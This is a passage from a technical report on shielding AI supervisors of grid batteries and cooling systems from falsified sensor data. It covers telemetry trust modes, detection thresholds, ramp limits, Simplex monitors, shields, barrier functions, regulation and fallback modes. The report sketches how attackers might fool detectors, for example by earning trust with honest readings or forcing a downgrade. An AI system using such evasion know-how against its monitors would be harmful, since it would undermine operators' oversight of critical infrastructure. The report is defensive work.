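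Caps reduce accuracy when nobody is attacking, because the supervisor discards accuracy that a hundred uncompromised devices could provide. They also reduce the number of votes. A utility with thousands of devices may have only three or four separate channels, and the half-of-sensors limit then applies to the channels. With three channels measuring the same quantity, the supervisor can outvote one false channel but not two.

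### Admitting telemetry fully, partly or not at all

Lotto and colleagues combine several of these ideas in a framework for deciding how much to trust each stream of telemetry. It builds on *zero trust*, a security approach that checks each request separately instead of trusting everything inside a company's network. Blocking a suspicious device is usually safe in office computing, but blocking a meter on a grid can leave operators unable to work out what is happening. The framework therefore decides separately whether operators can see a reading and how much that reading can influence automatic control. It has four modes.

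| Mode | Authorised staff can see the reading | Weight in the state estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Yes | 100% |
| Guarded | Yes | 35% |
| Observation-only | Yes | 0% |
| Isolated | No | 0% |

The estimate would be 65.3% with the third battery gauge in guarded mode, compared with 70.7% in full mode and 61% in either of the last two modes.

The software chooses a mode for each stream before the next set of readings arrives, so those readings cannot influence whether it admits them. It uses each device's probability of compromise to look for the mode changes that most reduce an overall score. The score weights remaining cyber risk at 60%, lost information at 30% and the disruption of changing modes at 10%. Half of the risk part measures how far false data could move the estimate, multiplied by the probability that the bad-data test would miss that data. The rest covers the spread of an intrusion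 between devices and the amount of suspect telemetry still coming in. To keep the search fast, the software considers at most ten devices and makes at most four changes at each step. It must isolate any stream whose probability of compromise reaches 90%.

Once the readings arrive, the software accepts the new state estimate only if it meets four conditions:

1. The admitted readings determine every unknown in the state.
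2. At least one spare reading remains for checking the others.
3. The estimate has not lost too much information.
4. The readings pass the bad-data test.

The third condition is a limit on

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}\,(H_J^{\mathsf T} W_J H_J)^{-1}}{\operatorname{tr}\,(H^{\mathsf T} W H)^{-1}} \le 5,$$

where $H$ and $W$ describe the full set of readings with their normal weights, and $H_J$ and $W_J$ describe the admitted ones with their trust weights. The trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, adds up the diagonal entries, which are the variances of the unknowns if the weights match the true errors. The software can therefore discard or down-weight suspect readings only until this total reaches five times its normal value. If the new estimate fails any of the four conditions, the controller may use the previous valid estimate for one step, but after a second failure in a row it can issue no new commands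 that depend on an estimate.

Lotto and colleagues tested the telemetry rules on a simulated 30-bus network with 55 measurements and 29 unknowns. Each of 2,000 runs began with five compromised devices and lasted 40 steps, during which the intrusion could spread to connected devices. They compared the four modes against both no enforcement and a simpler system that could only admit or isolate each stream.

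| Average result | No enforcement | Admit or isolate | Four modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices compromised | 9.0% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Attacks that passed the bad-data test and kept at least 5% of their intended effect | 69.9% | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| Telemetry visible to staff | 100% | 98.1% | 98.6% |
| Information ratio (1 is normal) | 1.0 | 4.1 | 4.3 |

Either form of enforcement was much better than none. But the four modes performed slightly worse than simple isolation on every measure except visibility, where they gained half a percentage point. Lotto and colleagues acknowledge this and describe it as a trade-off between containment and visibility. The information ratios are close to the limit of 5, but they include a penalty score of 100 for any step in which the admitted readings could not determine the state, so a few such steps could account for much of the average.

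Much of the improvement may have come from stopping the intrusion from spreading. Enforcement reduced the average number of compromised devices from about five to less than one, and an attacker with fewer devices is less able to produce convincing false data. The test therefore does not show how much the trust weights would protect against an intruder who already controlled a fixed set of meters. The attacks were also small, half the size of ordinary measurement noise, and came from a fixed collection that did not adapt to the defence.

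The information limit protects an estimate's precision but not its accuracy. On feeder A, with the forecast replacing the substation meter, removing feeder A's meter would raise the ratio to nearly 900 and leave no spare reading, so the software would have to reject that choice. Guarded mode would raise the ratio to only about 1.9, and the estimate would pass all four conditions. Yet a 10 MW falsification would still move the estimate by 9.98 MW, compared with 9.99 MW at full weight. Reducing a reading's weight achieves little when nothing accurate can take its place. Xia's estimator benefited from giving suspect telemetry less weight, but it also had smart meters to rely on.

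Another part of the simulated controller sets a firmer bound. It uses the state estimate only to divide demand among locations, then scales the result to match a protected forecast of total demand. False telemetry can therefore change where demand appears to be, but cannot change the total. In the case of feeders A and B, an attacker could still make 10 MW on one feeder appear to be on the other, but could not hide it altogether.

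In this framework, a *telemetry broker* applies the modes, and every reading that can affect an automatic decision has to pass through it or an equivalent. An attacker who controls the broker could give false data full weight and isolate the accurate meters. Lotto and colleagues warn that gateways placed in front of older devices can concentrate the risk of compromise in the same way.

### Attackers who earn trust

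A simple Bayesian score weights past good behaviour too heavily. Suppose a gauge starts with a 2% probability of being compromised and produces 20 readings without an alert. With the detector above, that probability falls so low that it would take 17 alerts in a row to bring it back above 50%. An attacker can therefore send 20 honest readings before starting to send false ones. Often the attacker doesn't even need to wait, because an old device still has its good record when it is taken over.

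The rule should not treat a device as permanently trustworthy or permanently compromised. If it allows a 1% chance of a takeover between readings, the estimated probability that a gauge is compromised never falls much below 1%, however long the gauge has gone without an alert. One alert then raises the estimate to 17%, and a second raises it to 80%. But this also makes the rule more sensitive to false alarms. If an uncompromised gauge sends a reading every four seconds and 5% of its readings cause false alerts at random, it will have two in a row about 54 times a day.

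An attacker can also cause a detector to flag accurate sensors. When two of the three battery gauges falsely read 90%, a detector that compares them will flag the one that correctly reads 62%. Each alert lowers that gauge's weight, so the falsified gauges gain influence over time. To avoid this, alerts should be based on evidence other than disagreement with the majority, such as failed authentication or a comparison with a separate channel.

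### Honest outliers in an emergency

Robust averaging, such as taking the median, is suitable only for readings that are supposed to be equal. Otherwise, it can hide an outlier that may be the most important reading in a real emergency. Suppose three thermometers in a battery read 31°C, 30°C and 58°C. The median of 31°C is a sensible estimate if all three measure the same air. But if each sits beside a different group of cells, one group may be overheating, and the median would hide it.

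Limits on how fast an estimate can change have a similar drawback. If each reading can move feeder A's estimated load by at most 1 MW, a sudden false drop from 50 to 40 MW takes ten readings to have its full effect, but a real rise from 40 to 50 MW takes just as long to appear. With a reading every four seconds, the estimate would not pass the 45 MW limit for 24 seconds. That delay hardly matters for a cable that heats slowly, but it is far too long for correcting the grid's frequency.

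*From Sensors to Silicon* (Darvishi, 2026) describes the same difficulty in small devices that run AI models on their own sensor data. Faults, attacks and legitimate changes in workload can produce similar symptoms but need different responses, and the wrong response can make the problem worse. Darvishi proposes combining evidence about the sensor, the processor, the power supply and the communications before choosing a response. An energy operator could check feeder A in the same way, because a real surge should also warm the cable and lower the voltage at its far end.

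If there is no time to find out which reading is wrong, the supervisor can choose which kind of mistake to risk. When it decides whether to cut non-essential loads to save the battery, it could use the lowest of the three charge readings. A single gauge that falsely reads 90% would then have no effect, but one that falsely reads 20% would cause unnecessary cuts. An attacker who wanted to switch off those loads would therefore need to control only one gauge.

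## Limiting what the system may do when inputs are in doubt

A supervisor that plans from the lowest of three charge readings risks underestimating the charge, which would do less harm than overestimating it. It can compare the harm from each possible error in the same way before any action that depends on a doubtful input.

### How much doubt an action can bear

Suppose an action gains $G$ if the input behind it is true and loses $L$ if the input is false, both measured against doing nothing. If $p$ is the probability that the input is false, the expected result of acting is

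$$(1-p)\,G - p\,L,$$

which is positive only when

$$p < \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

Charging the battery on feeder A might earn its owner $200 in an afternoon. If a false reading would lead to a ruined cable costing $50,000, the threshold is 200/50,200, or about 0.4%. If a relay would trip before any damage, limiting the cost to $300, the threshold is 40%. With the same battery, meter and profit, the second owner can accept a probability of a false reading that is a hundred times higher.

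If a meter has a 2% chance of being compromised, the supervisor can take the $300 risk but not the $50,000 one. With the detector that Lotto and colleagues simulated, one alert would raise the probability to 27%, which is still low enough for the smaller risk, but a second alert would make it too high. If the estimate allows for new takeovers, it stays near 1% however good the meter's record is, and that is too high for the larger risk. The supervisor could take the larger risk if two independent meters agreed, because both would have to be false. If each has a 2% chance of being false, the chance that both are is 0.04%.

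Doubt should therefore restrict severe and irreversible actions first. A supervisor with slightly suspect inputs should lose permission to install firmware, change relay settings or switch lines long before it loses permission to adjust a thermostat by half a degree. Reversible actions have a smaller $L$ because their harm builds up only until somebody undoes them. Battery charging can be stopped in seconds, but replacing a large transformer can take more than a year.

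Doing nothing is sometimes dangerous. If feeder A really carries 50 MW, an idle battery leaves the cable overloaded. If discharging saves a $50,000 cable when the high reading is true and wastes $200 when it is false, the supervisor should discharge unless the probability that the reading is false exceeds 99.6%.

The reading itself can also change $p$. Suppose feeder A's load really falls to 40 MW on 5% of hot afternoons, and an attacker who controls the meter always reports 40 MW on such days. Starting from a 2% chance that the meter is compromised, a reading of 40 MW raises the probability to

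$$\frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 29\%.$$

No detector has raised an alert, but the reading is suspect because an attacker would want to send it and it is rarely true. A supervisor that used the 2% figure every day would underestimate the risk on the days that matter most.

The formula also gives the most that checking a reading first is worth. With a 2% chance of a false reading and a possible loss of $50,000, the supervisor would refuse to charge without a check. A perfect check lets it earn the $200 in the 98% of cases where the reading is true, so the check is worth up to $196. If the possible loss is only $300, the supervisor would charge anyway, and the check is worth at most $6. Reading smart meters on demand makes sense for the first decision but probably not for the second.

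### Limiting speed as well as size

A *ramp limit* restricts how fast a set-point can change. If a battery's charging power can rise by at most $r$ MW per minute, and somebody detects a false input and stops the increase within $T$ minutes, the extra flow on the feeder is at most

$$r \times T.$$

With a ramp limit of 0.5 MW a minute and a detection time of 10 minutes, the battery's power can change by at most 5 MW before the false reading is detected. Suppose a false reading made feeder A appear to have 10 MW to spare on the hot afternoon. An unrestricted supervisor could immediately charge the battery at its full 10 MW, raising the true flow from 50 to 60 MW. With the ramp limit, the flow would reach 55 MW after ten minutes. The increase is proportional to the detection time, so detection in four minutes would limit the flow to 52 MW.

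The limit should apply only in the dangerous direction. If charging power can also fall by only 0.5 MW a minute, the load on the cable takes another ten minutes to return to its starting level. An operator therefore needs to know which direction is dangerous, and that can change. Discharging relieves feeder A in the afternoon, but it may leave the battery empty for the evening peak.

The weak part of the bound is $T$, because the bad-data tests may never detect a consistent attack. The battery then keeps ramping until it reaches its rating, and the ramp limit only delays the overload. An operator can avoid this by making the permission to charge expire. If charging stops after ten minutes unless a fresh reading from a separate channel supports it, $T$ is ten minutes even if nobody notices the attack.

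Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, propose something similar for telephone networks. Each automated decision would carry a record of the assumptions it depends on, and its approval would lapse when one of them stopped being true. They also warn that two controllers can make decisions that are acceptable separately but cause trouble together. On feeder A, the controllers for a battery and a bank of car chargers could both detect the same 5 MW of spare capacity and both use it. The proposal is an early design without test results, but the problem exists wherever several programs control equipment on one cable.

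Some equipment, such as batteries that must reverse their full power within a second, can't accept a useful ramp limit. A cap on total power would suit these batteries better, as would a local frequency measurement that must agree before the battery responds. A platform that controls hundreds of batteries also needs a ramp limit on their combined power.

### Turning doubt into a margin

An optimiser can also account for doubt in its constraints. In *robust optimisation*, the engineer defines an *uncertainty set*, which contains every value that the unknown quantity might take, and requires the plan to be safe for all of them. If feeder A's load may be up to $\Delta$ above the estimate $\hat L$, the charging power must satisfy

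$$b \le 45 - \hat L - \Delta.$$

A *chance constraint* allows a small probability $\varepsilon$ of breaking the limit:

$$P(L + b > 45) \le \varepsilon.$$

If the error is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, this becomes

$$b \le 45 - \hat L - z_{1-\varepsilon}\,\sigma,$$

where $z_{1-\varepsilon}$ is the number of standard deviations that the error exceeds with probability $\varepsilon$. For a 40 MW reading with a 0.4 MW error and $\varepsilon = 1\%$, $z$ is 2.33 and the margin is 0.9 MW. The supervisor can charge at 4.1 MW instead of 5.

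That margin is adequate for noise but almost useless against an attacker who subtracts 10 MW. When the formula includes the attack, the required margin jumps as the attack becomes more likely. Suppose the reading is 10 MW too low with probability $p$ and otherwise has only ordinary noise. If $p$ is 0.5%, the attack uses up half of the permitted 1%, and raising the margin to 1.0 MW keeps the noise within the other half. If $p$ is 2%, the optimiser has to leave a margin of about 10 MW. A small change in $p$, which nobody can estimate well, therefore determines whether the battery may charge at all.

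The size and timing of noise don't depend on what would hurt the grid, whereas an attacker can choose both to cause harm. With noise, a 1% chance of exceeding the limit might mean a few slightly overloaded hours scattered through the year. An attacker can time every false reading for the hottest afternoons and make it as large as will pass the system's checks. Karangelos, Jafari Anarjan and Wehenkel (2023), in *Arbitrating between preventive and corrective cyber-physical risk mitigation*, make this point about the planning methods that transmission operators already use to ensure the grid can survive the loss of any one component. Those methods can draw on statistics about how often lines and generators fail. Such statistics don't necessarily exist for attacks, and attackers look for unknown weaknesses as well as known ones.

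The planning problem that Karangelos and colleagues start from minimises

$$f_0 + \mathbb{E}_c\,[f_c],$$

where $f_0$ is the cost of *preventive* control, which the operator pays in advance, and $f_c$ is the cost of *corrective* control after event $c$. Leaving spare capacity on feeder A is preventive. Letting the battery charge and reversing it if the cable overloads is corrective, and usually cheaper. But an operator can correct only a problem that the control room knows about, and the loads and line ratings in this calculation all come through SCADA or related systems. Against an attack that hides its effects, preventive limits deserve more weight than their cost on ordinary days would suggest.

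A blanket margin can make these limits too strict. Xia found that a 1% margin blocked every safe solar request. An uncertainty set can be smaller if it reflects which channels an attacker could reach. Suppose the substation meter is well protected and reads 80 MW, while the meters on feeders A and B both report 40 MW and could both be false. If feeder B has never carried less than 28 MW at that hour, feeder A carries at most 52 MW. Discharging a battery at 7 MW keeps the cable within its limit even then. The discharge is wasted if both feeders really do carry 40 MW, and the method fails if feeder B's load falls below its previous minimum.

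### Degrees of authority

An operator can define several levels of authority for an AI supervisor in advance and decide what evidence moves it between them. Doubt about its inputs rarely justifies switching it off completely. For the battery on feeder A, the levels might look like this.

| Level | What the supervisor may do | What puts it there |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | Any set-point within the normal limits | Readings are fresh and separate channels agree |
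| Narrowed range | Discharge freely; charge at up to 1 MW, with a ramp limit | One alert, a silent meter, or conditions unlike those in training |
| Recommendation only | Propose set-points for an operator to approve | Separate channels disagree about whether the feeder is overloaded |
| No control | Nothing; a simpler controller runs the battery | A confirmed intruder, or doubt about the command channel |

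The system's authority should depend on the type of action as well as on how suspect the inputs are at the time. A single setting for all actions would either restrict dangerous ones too little or block harmless ones too soon. At the same level of suspicion, a supervisor might keep full control of a building's fans, control its battery only within a narrow range, and only recommend changes to switches.

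Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, sort human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure into four modes. They would have a system act with no routine human involvement on tasks such as balancing load within milliseconds, and act under a supervisor who can interrupt it during steady operation and predictive maintenance. When restoring service, it would wait for approval before each important action. In a crisis, it would work within goals and limits that people set. One system may use several modes together or switch between them. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not test whether operators can handle the switching.

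They would give people more authority in a crisis because AI may fail in conditions that its designers never modelled. They also acknowledge that stress and overload make human judgement worse during a crisis. When inputs are false, switching to a recommendation-only mode is a real restriction only if the operator can consult something besides the supervisor's telemetry, such as a crew at the substation by phone or a thermometer on the cable.

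If a battery must respond within a second, nobody can approve its actions one by one. When inputs are in doubt, the system can then only work within a narrowed range or give up control, and the operator has to set that range beforehand.

An attacker can try to manipulate the authority levels. For example, someone who wants the battery idle might send obviously false readings to trigger a downgrade. Designers therefore need to choose the controller that takes over, and the evidence required to restore authority, as carefully as they choose the triggers.

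### Simplex, shields and barrier functions

Control engineers have several standard designs for limiting an untrusted controller. The oldest is the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It pairs an advanced controller with a simpler one that engineers understand well, and a monitor switches control between them. Sha gave the Boeing 777 as an example, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a second one that uses the proven control laws of the older 747.

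The monitor needs to know the *recoverable set* $R$, which contains every state from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe. It leaves the advanced controller in charge only while the next state is certain to stay in $R$:

$$f(x, a) \in R.$$

The monitor should take over before a limit is broken. Suppose feeder A's load can rise by 1 MW a minute, the simple controller can cut the battery's charging power by 2 MW a minute, and the monitor checks once a minute. If the flow is 44 MW at one check, the load could bring it to 45 MW by the next. After that, the simple controller can reduce the flow faster than the load raises it. The monitor should therefore take over whenever the flow exceeds 44 MW.

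A *shield* corrects individual actions and leaves the advanced controller in control. Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields for reinforcement learning in 2018. Engineers write a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment, and software works out in advance which actions leave at least one safe way to continue. The shield can either offer the controller only those actions or replace an unsafe action after the controller chooses it.

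A shield can catch mistakes that an action gate like Rafy's would let through, because that gate checks only the flows right after one action. Suppose feeder A will need 5 MW from the battery for two hours this evening. Selling 8 MWh in the afternoon breaks no limit, but if it leaves less than 10 MWh in the battery, an overload that evening becomes unavoidable. A shield whose model includes the evening would block the sale. Working out the safe actions gets much harder as the number of possible states grows, so shields suit a battery or a microgrid better than a national network.

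*Control barrier functions* do a similar job for quantities that change smoothly. The engineer defines a function $h$ that is positive when the system is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. Each action must then satisfy

$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_t), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1,$$

so the system can use up only a fraction $\gamma$ of its remaining margin at each step. For feeder A, $h$ is 45 MW minus the flow. At 40 MW the margin is 5 MW, and with $\gamma = 0.2$ the flow may rise by 1 MW in the first step and by 0.8 MW in the next. It approaches 45 MW without passing it. If the supervisor proposes charging at 5 MW immediately, a filter picks the nearest set-point that meets the condition, which is 1 MW.

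All three designs can come with mathematical proofs, but the proofs assume that the monitor knows the true state. If an attacker subtracts 10 MW from the flow reading, the barrier function is 10 MW too high, and the filter lets the true flow approach 55 MW. The Simplex monitor takes over at a reading of 44 MW, when the true flow is 54 MW. The shield chooses from actions that would be safe if the reading were correct. All three designs still protect against a faulty AI supervisor, but they protect against a false reading only up to the margin the engineers left.

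One remedy is to give the monitor a sensor on a separate path. Another is to require the condition to hold in every state that fits the evidence. If the meters read 40 MW on feeder A, 30 MW on the other feeder and 80 MW at the substation, and only one meter is false, feeder A carries either 40 or 50 MW. A conservative filter would use the higher figure and make the battery discharge at 5 MW. This method works here only because the attacker left the readings inconsistent with each other.

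### Google's data-centre cooling

The best-known example of layered limits on a working AI supervisor is the system that controls cooling in Google's data centres. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind reported that a machine-learning system had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. Staff carried out that system's recommendations. In August 2018 the companies announced that a newer version was directly controlling the cooling equipment, under the operators' supervision.

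Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors and sent them to neural networks in the cloud. The networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The actions then had to pass through several restrictions:

1. The software estimated its confidence in each possible action and discarded those with low confidence.
2. It checked the remaining actions against safety limits that the data-centre operators had written.
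3. The site's own control system checked the chosen action again, against its own limits, before carrying it out.

Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the system would then return to conventional rules. Google also gave the AI a narrower operating range than the earlier recommendation system had, accepting smaller savings to make it more reliable. The companies reported that savings grew from about 12% at the start to about 30% after about nine months.

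Each layer would handle false data differently. The confidence filter could reject actions when the readings look unlike the training data, but readings copied from a normal day would look familiar. A local limit on how warm the chilled water may be set would hold whatever the sensors reported, because it applies to the command. A limit on the temperature of the air reaching the servers would hold only if the sensors measuring that temperature were correct. The 2018 announcement dealt with reliability and described no test against falsified sensor data, so the system is evidence that layered limits are practical but not that they would stop an attacker.

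The approach later spread beyond Google's sites. In 2022 DeepMind and Google described live trials with the building-equipment company Trane, in which a learned controller cut energy use by about 9% and 13% at two commercial facilities. Former DeepMind and Google staff founded Phaidra, which sells AI control for industrial cooling. It is hard to establish from public accounts how many of Google's data centres run under direct AI control today.

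### What official guidance requires

The most relevant U.S. guidance is the December 2025 set of principles on AI in industrial control, written by CISA and its partner agencies. It tells operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs fall below safety or performance standards, and to ensure that every AI-enabled process can revert to traditional automation or manual control. Where AI is actively changing control logic, the guidance suggests using safety thresholds or alternative sensors to trigger human intervention. It also recommends training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, including voltage readings and their own senses.

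This is close to graded authority, but the agencies give no threshold values and no method for choosing them. A threshold on the AI's outputs would also miss the attack on feeder A, where the supervisor's output is a reasonable response to a false input. The suggestion about alternative sensors does address that attack. All of the guidance is voluntary.

CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other departments and agencies, covers industrial equipment in general and assumes that an intruder is already inside. It recommends two ways of detecting abnormal behaviour. One compares activity with a statistical baseline built from past operation, which has to include every way the plant normally operates. The other uses engineering knowledge to define the valid range of behaviour, much as a simple safety system does. The second is well suited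 to setting limits on an AI supervisor, because an intruder cannot shift the valid range by slowly changing what looks normal.

CISA also advises operators to decide in advance when to isolate equipment, shut it down or keep it running, and who has the authority to do so. If an intruder reaches the network that carries safety functions, shutting down may prevent an injury even though it causes a financial loss, but continuing may be reasonable if the affected machine is a disconnected engineering workstation. Cutting connections can cause an accident, so security staff must agree with the plant's operators on which functions can continue and for how long. These decisions compare losses as the threshold $G/(G+L)$ does, but use judgement instead of numbers.

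The National Security Agency issued its own zero-trust guidance in October 2026, mainly for defence networks. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, the agency warns that adding AI to industrial systems creates new risks and new openings for attackers.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its rules for energy systems do not apply yet. They cover AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity, gas, heating or water, among other services. The Act does not ban fully automated operation, as Sharma and Pursiainen explain, but it requires designs that people can oversee, including, where relevant, built-in constraints that the system cannot override. Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to manipulate them, including inputs designed to cause mistakes.

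These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to critical infrastructure and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts. Private operators' systems in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

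Many AI energy managers may not fall under these rules. Under the amended definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a component is a safety component if it performs a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* says that features which only help users or optimise performance are not automatically high-risk, provided their failure poses no such danger. McCann FitzGerald describes the route into the critical-infrastructure category as narrow, based on draft guidelines the European Commission published in May 2026.

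The supervisor on feeder A is a borderline case. Its owner could argue that it only saves money and that the relay provides the safety. A regulator could answer that the supervisor can overload a cable, and that an attacker might have altered the relay's settings too. If the owner's view prevails, the Act's requirements on oversight and resistance to manipulation would not apply to the supervisor, even though false readings can make it harm the grid.

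The United States has no equivalent law for AI supervisors, although the CIP standards set general security requirements for larger grid operators. In October 2026, an industry coalition asked CISA for mandatory minimum security rules for industrial equipment, after attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that the proposal covers only federally owned equipment, so it would leave most utilities' batteries and solar plants under current rules.

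## Fallback modes, false alarms and recovery of trust

When an operator removes the battery on feeder A from the AI supervisor's control, something or someone else has to set its power. The usual choices are to hold the last verified set-point, let a local controller act on its own measurements, apply default settings stored in the device, or put a person in charge. None of these is safe for every device or indefinitely.

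### Holding still

Holding the last set-point needs only a local controller that stores it, and it works well for short interruptions. *Evaluation of Communication Issues in Primal-Dual-Based Distributed Energy Resource Management Systems (DERMS)* (2023) simulated a system that coordinates DERs while its communication links failed at random. As failures on the links that carry set-points grew longer, the failure rate that the system could tolerate fell and then levelled off, probably because a device holding its last set-point was still close to where a new command would have put it.

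On feeder A, the safe holding time is the spare capacity divided by how fast the load is rising. If the battery is idle and the load is 40 MW and rising by 2 MW an hour, the cable reaches its 45 MW limit in two and a half hours. If the battery is charging at 5 MW, the cable is already at its limit, and any further rise overloads it. If the battery is discharging at 5 MW with 15 MWh left, it can continue for only three hours, and then the cable has to carry another 5 MW. Holding also keeps non-essential loads running when the supervisor should have shed them.

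The set-point in force when an alarm sounds may itself result from false data. If the false readings began an hour earlier, the controller should return to the last set-point that a separate channel supported. If that set-point is too old to be safe, the battery needs a different fallback.

### Local control and default settings

A local controller can keep adjusting a battery without any outside messages. One common method is *droop control*, which raises the battery's output as the grid's frequency falls:

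$$P = P_0 + k\,(60 - f).$$

Here $P_0$ is the output at 60 Hz, $f$ is the frequency and $k$ sets the strength of the response. Suppose the batteries on an isolated microgrid have a combined $k$ of 5 MW per Hz, and demand rises by 1 MW. The frequency must fall to 59.8 Hz before the batteries supply all the extra power, and it stays there because their output would return to $P_0$ at 60 Hz. *Large-Signal Stability Analysis of Optimization-Based Secondary Control for Distributed Energy Resources* (2026) describes this lasting frequency error as a general property of droop control.

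In simulations in *Empowering the Grid* (2024), the error under plain droop control left the frequency at about 59.8 Hz, below the safe limit. An improved local controller kept the frequency within limits by changing the inverters' set-points whenever it left the safe range.

Local control lasts as long as the battery has energy to supply or room to store more. It needs accurate local sensors and correct settings, and it's the wrong choice when local measurements don't reveal the danger. The battery on feeder A can measure frequency and voltage at its own terminals, but neither shows that the cable near the substation is carrying 50 MW.

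Default settings suit large numbers of small devices that depend on customers' internet connections. SA Power Networks' *Solar Flexible Exports* describes an Australian example, in which a home's solar export limit varies between a minimum of 0 or 1.5 kW and a maximum of 10 kW per phase. According to BSGIP's *CSIP AUS v1.2 explainer May 2025 release* (2025), a guide to the communication rules for such devices, those that lose contact with the utility should finish their stored schedule, then move gradually to a default limit. The standard ramp is about 17% of rated power per minute, so a 10 kW system takes about five minutes to fall to 1.5 kW. If 100,000 such systems lost their connection together, their output could fall by 850 MW, and the ramp would give other generators time to replace it. BSGIP also advises utilities to taper the schedules towards the default limits, so that the drop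 is smaller when the schedules run out.

A device can stay at a low export limit for days without harming the grid, although its owner loses money. But a default of zero output would be wrong for the battery on feeder A on the hot afternoon, when the battery has to discharge to relieve the cable. Finishing the stored schedule would also be a mistake if an attacker wrote it.

Devices do not always follow these rules. *Learnings from CSIP-AUS Testing for Dynamic Connections* (Bletchly, 2025) reports tests by the utility Energy Queensland. In the laboratory, a solar power system dropped to its minimum limit immediately instead of gradually. When its gateway was unreachable, it went to 0 kW instead of the agreed 1.5 kW. In August 2024, the utility lowered the limits at customers' homes for 15 minutes and checked their smart meters. Of the sampled homes that had variable limits and were in contact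 with the utility, 43% exported more power than they should have.

### Control by hand

Manual operation needs instruments that the attacker can't alter and staff who can reach the equipment. In Ukraine in 2015, crews restored power this way within several hours. Manual operation can continue as long as there are enough staff, but people can't correct the grid's frequency by hand within a second or run 400 batteries by telephone. It may also start too late. If a crew needs 90 minutes to reach feeder A and the overload would damage the cable in an hour, a local controller has to stop the battery charging first.

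An attacker may have tampered with the fallback too. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025) points out that some earlier designs switch to a controller on the same network and assume that it is immune to attack. The attackers in Poland corrupted the local controllers at wind and solar farms, so falling back to local control is not necessarily safe.

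### Switching while there is still time

Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026), in *RISK*, studied attacks that a plant detects only when too little time or space remains for its recovery procedure to work. In one scenario on a water-treatment testbed, the alarm sounds when the tank's level reaches 90, and water overflows above 100. When the recovery begins, the level is 96 and rising by 1.5 a second, and the inlet valve takes three seconds to close. The level therefore reaches 100.5, even though the operator responds correctly. In another scenario, the recovery itself is dangerous, because venting an overheated chemical reactor overloads the equipment that neutralises its gases.

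The supervisor therefore has to leave room for the fallback during normal operation. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) does this for robots by restricting normal control so that a simple controller could always take over safely, even after losing some measurements. On feeder A, the battery needed 10 MWh in reserve to prevent an evening overload. If the charge gauge may be wrong by 3 MWh, it has to read at least 13 MWh. The owner cannot use the extra 3 MWh on any such day, even when there is no attack.

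Switching has costs of its own. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) derives a rule for a system whose behaviour is fully predictable, under which it should switch when

$$x^{\mathsf T} M x > \lambda + (s_1 - s_0).$$

Here $x$ is the system's state, $M$ measures how much future cost the fallback would save in that state, $\lambda$ is the one-off cost of switching, and $s_1 - s_0$ is the value of the service lost. The rule explains why a brief, harmless disturbance shouldn't trigger a fallback. But it assumes that the operator knows $x$, and false data make $x$ uncertain.

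### A hundred alarms for one attack

A check that runs every five minutes runs 105,120 times a year. If it raises a false alarm 0.1% of the time, it produces about 105 false alarms a year, or two a week. If there is one attack a year and the check has a 90% chance of catching it, fewer than 1% of the alarms are real.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about office computers. In his example, a small site produces a million log entries a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of 0.001% for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Research on power stations and paper mills suggested to him that operators would stop trusting a detector well before half its alarms were false, though he found no experiments on the question in computer security. If he is right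 about operators, the staff on feeder A would soon ignore a check whose alarms are false more than 99% of the time, and would probably ignore the real alarm too.

A second check changes the numbers if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. Suppose the second check also catches 90% of attacks and has a 1% false-alarm rate. The table is based on one attack a year, counted as a single event.

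| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms a year | Chance of catching the attack | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 105 | 90% | 0.8% |
| Both checks must agree | 1 | 81% | 44% |
| Both must agree, but half of the first check's false alarms have a cause that also triggers the second | 53 | 81% | 1.5% |
| Either check is enough | 1,155 | 99% | 0.09% |

The second check is ten times as likely as the first to raise a false alarm, but it still removes 99% of the first check's false alarms. Most of that benefit disappears if the two checks share a weakness, such as a network model that is wrong whenever a crew switches a line without updating the model. The 81% figure also assumes that the checks are independent, but a consistent attack that evades one residual test will probably evade another.

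Whether a system should fall back on every alarm depends on the cost of false alarms and on the damage and frequency of attacks. If each alarm costs the owner $200 in lost charging profit, 105 false alarms a year cost $21,000. Catching 90% of attacks that would each ruin a $50,000 cable saves $45,000 a year if there is one attack a year, but only $4,500 a year if there is one every ten years. Requiring both checks to agree before falling back cuts the cost of false alarms to about $210 a year and still saves about $4,050 a year if there is one attack every ten years.

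*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting before acting on an alarm, because responding to every alarm is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. On a grid, the harm can grow during the wait. A sensible compromise is to cap the battery's charging rate at its current level after the first alarm, run a second check within minutes, and switch to the fallback mode only if the check confirms the alarm.

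### Forcing the fallback on purpose

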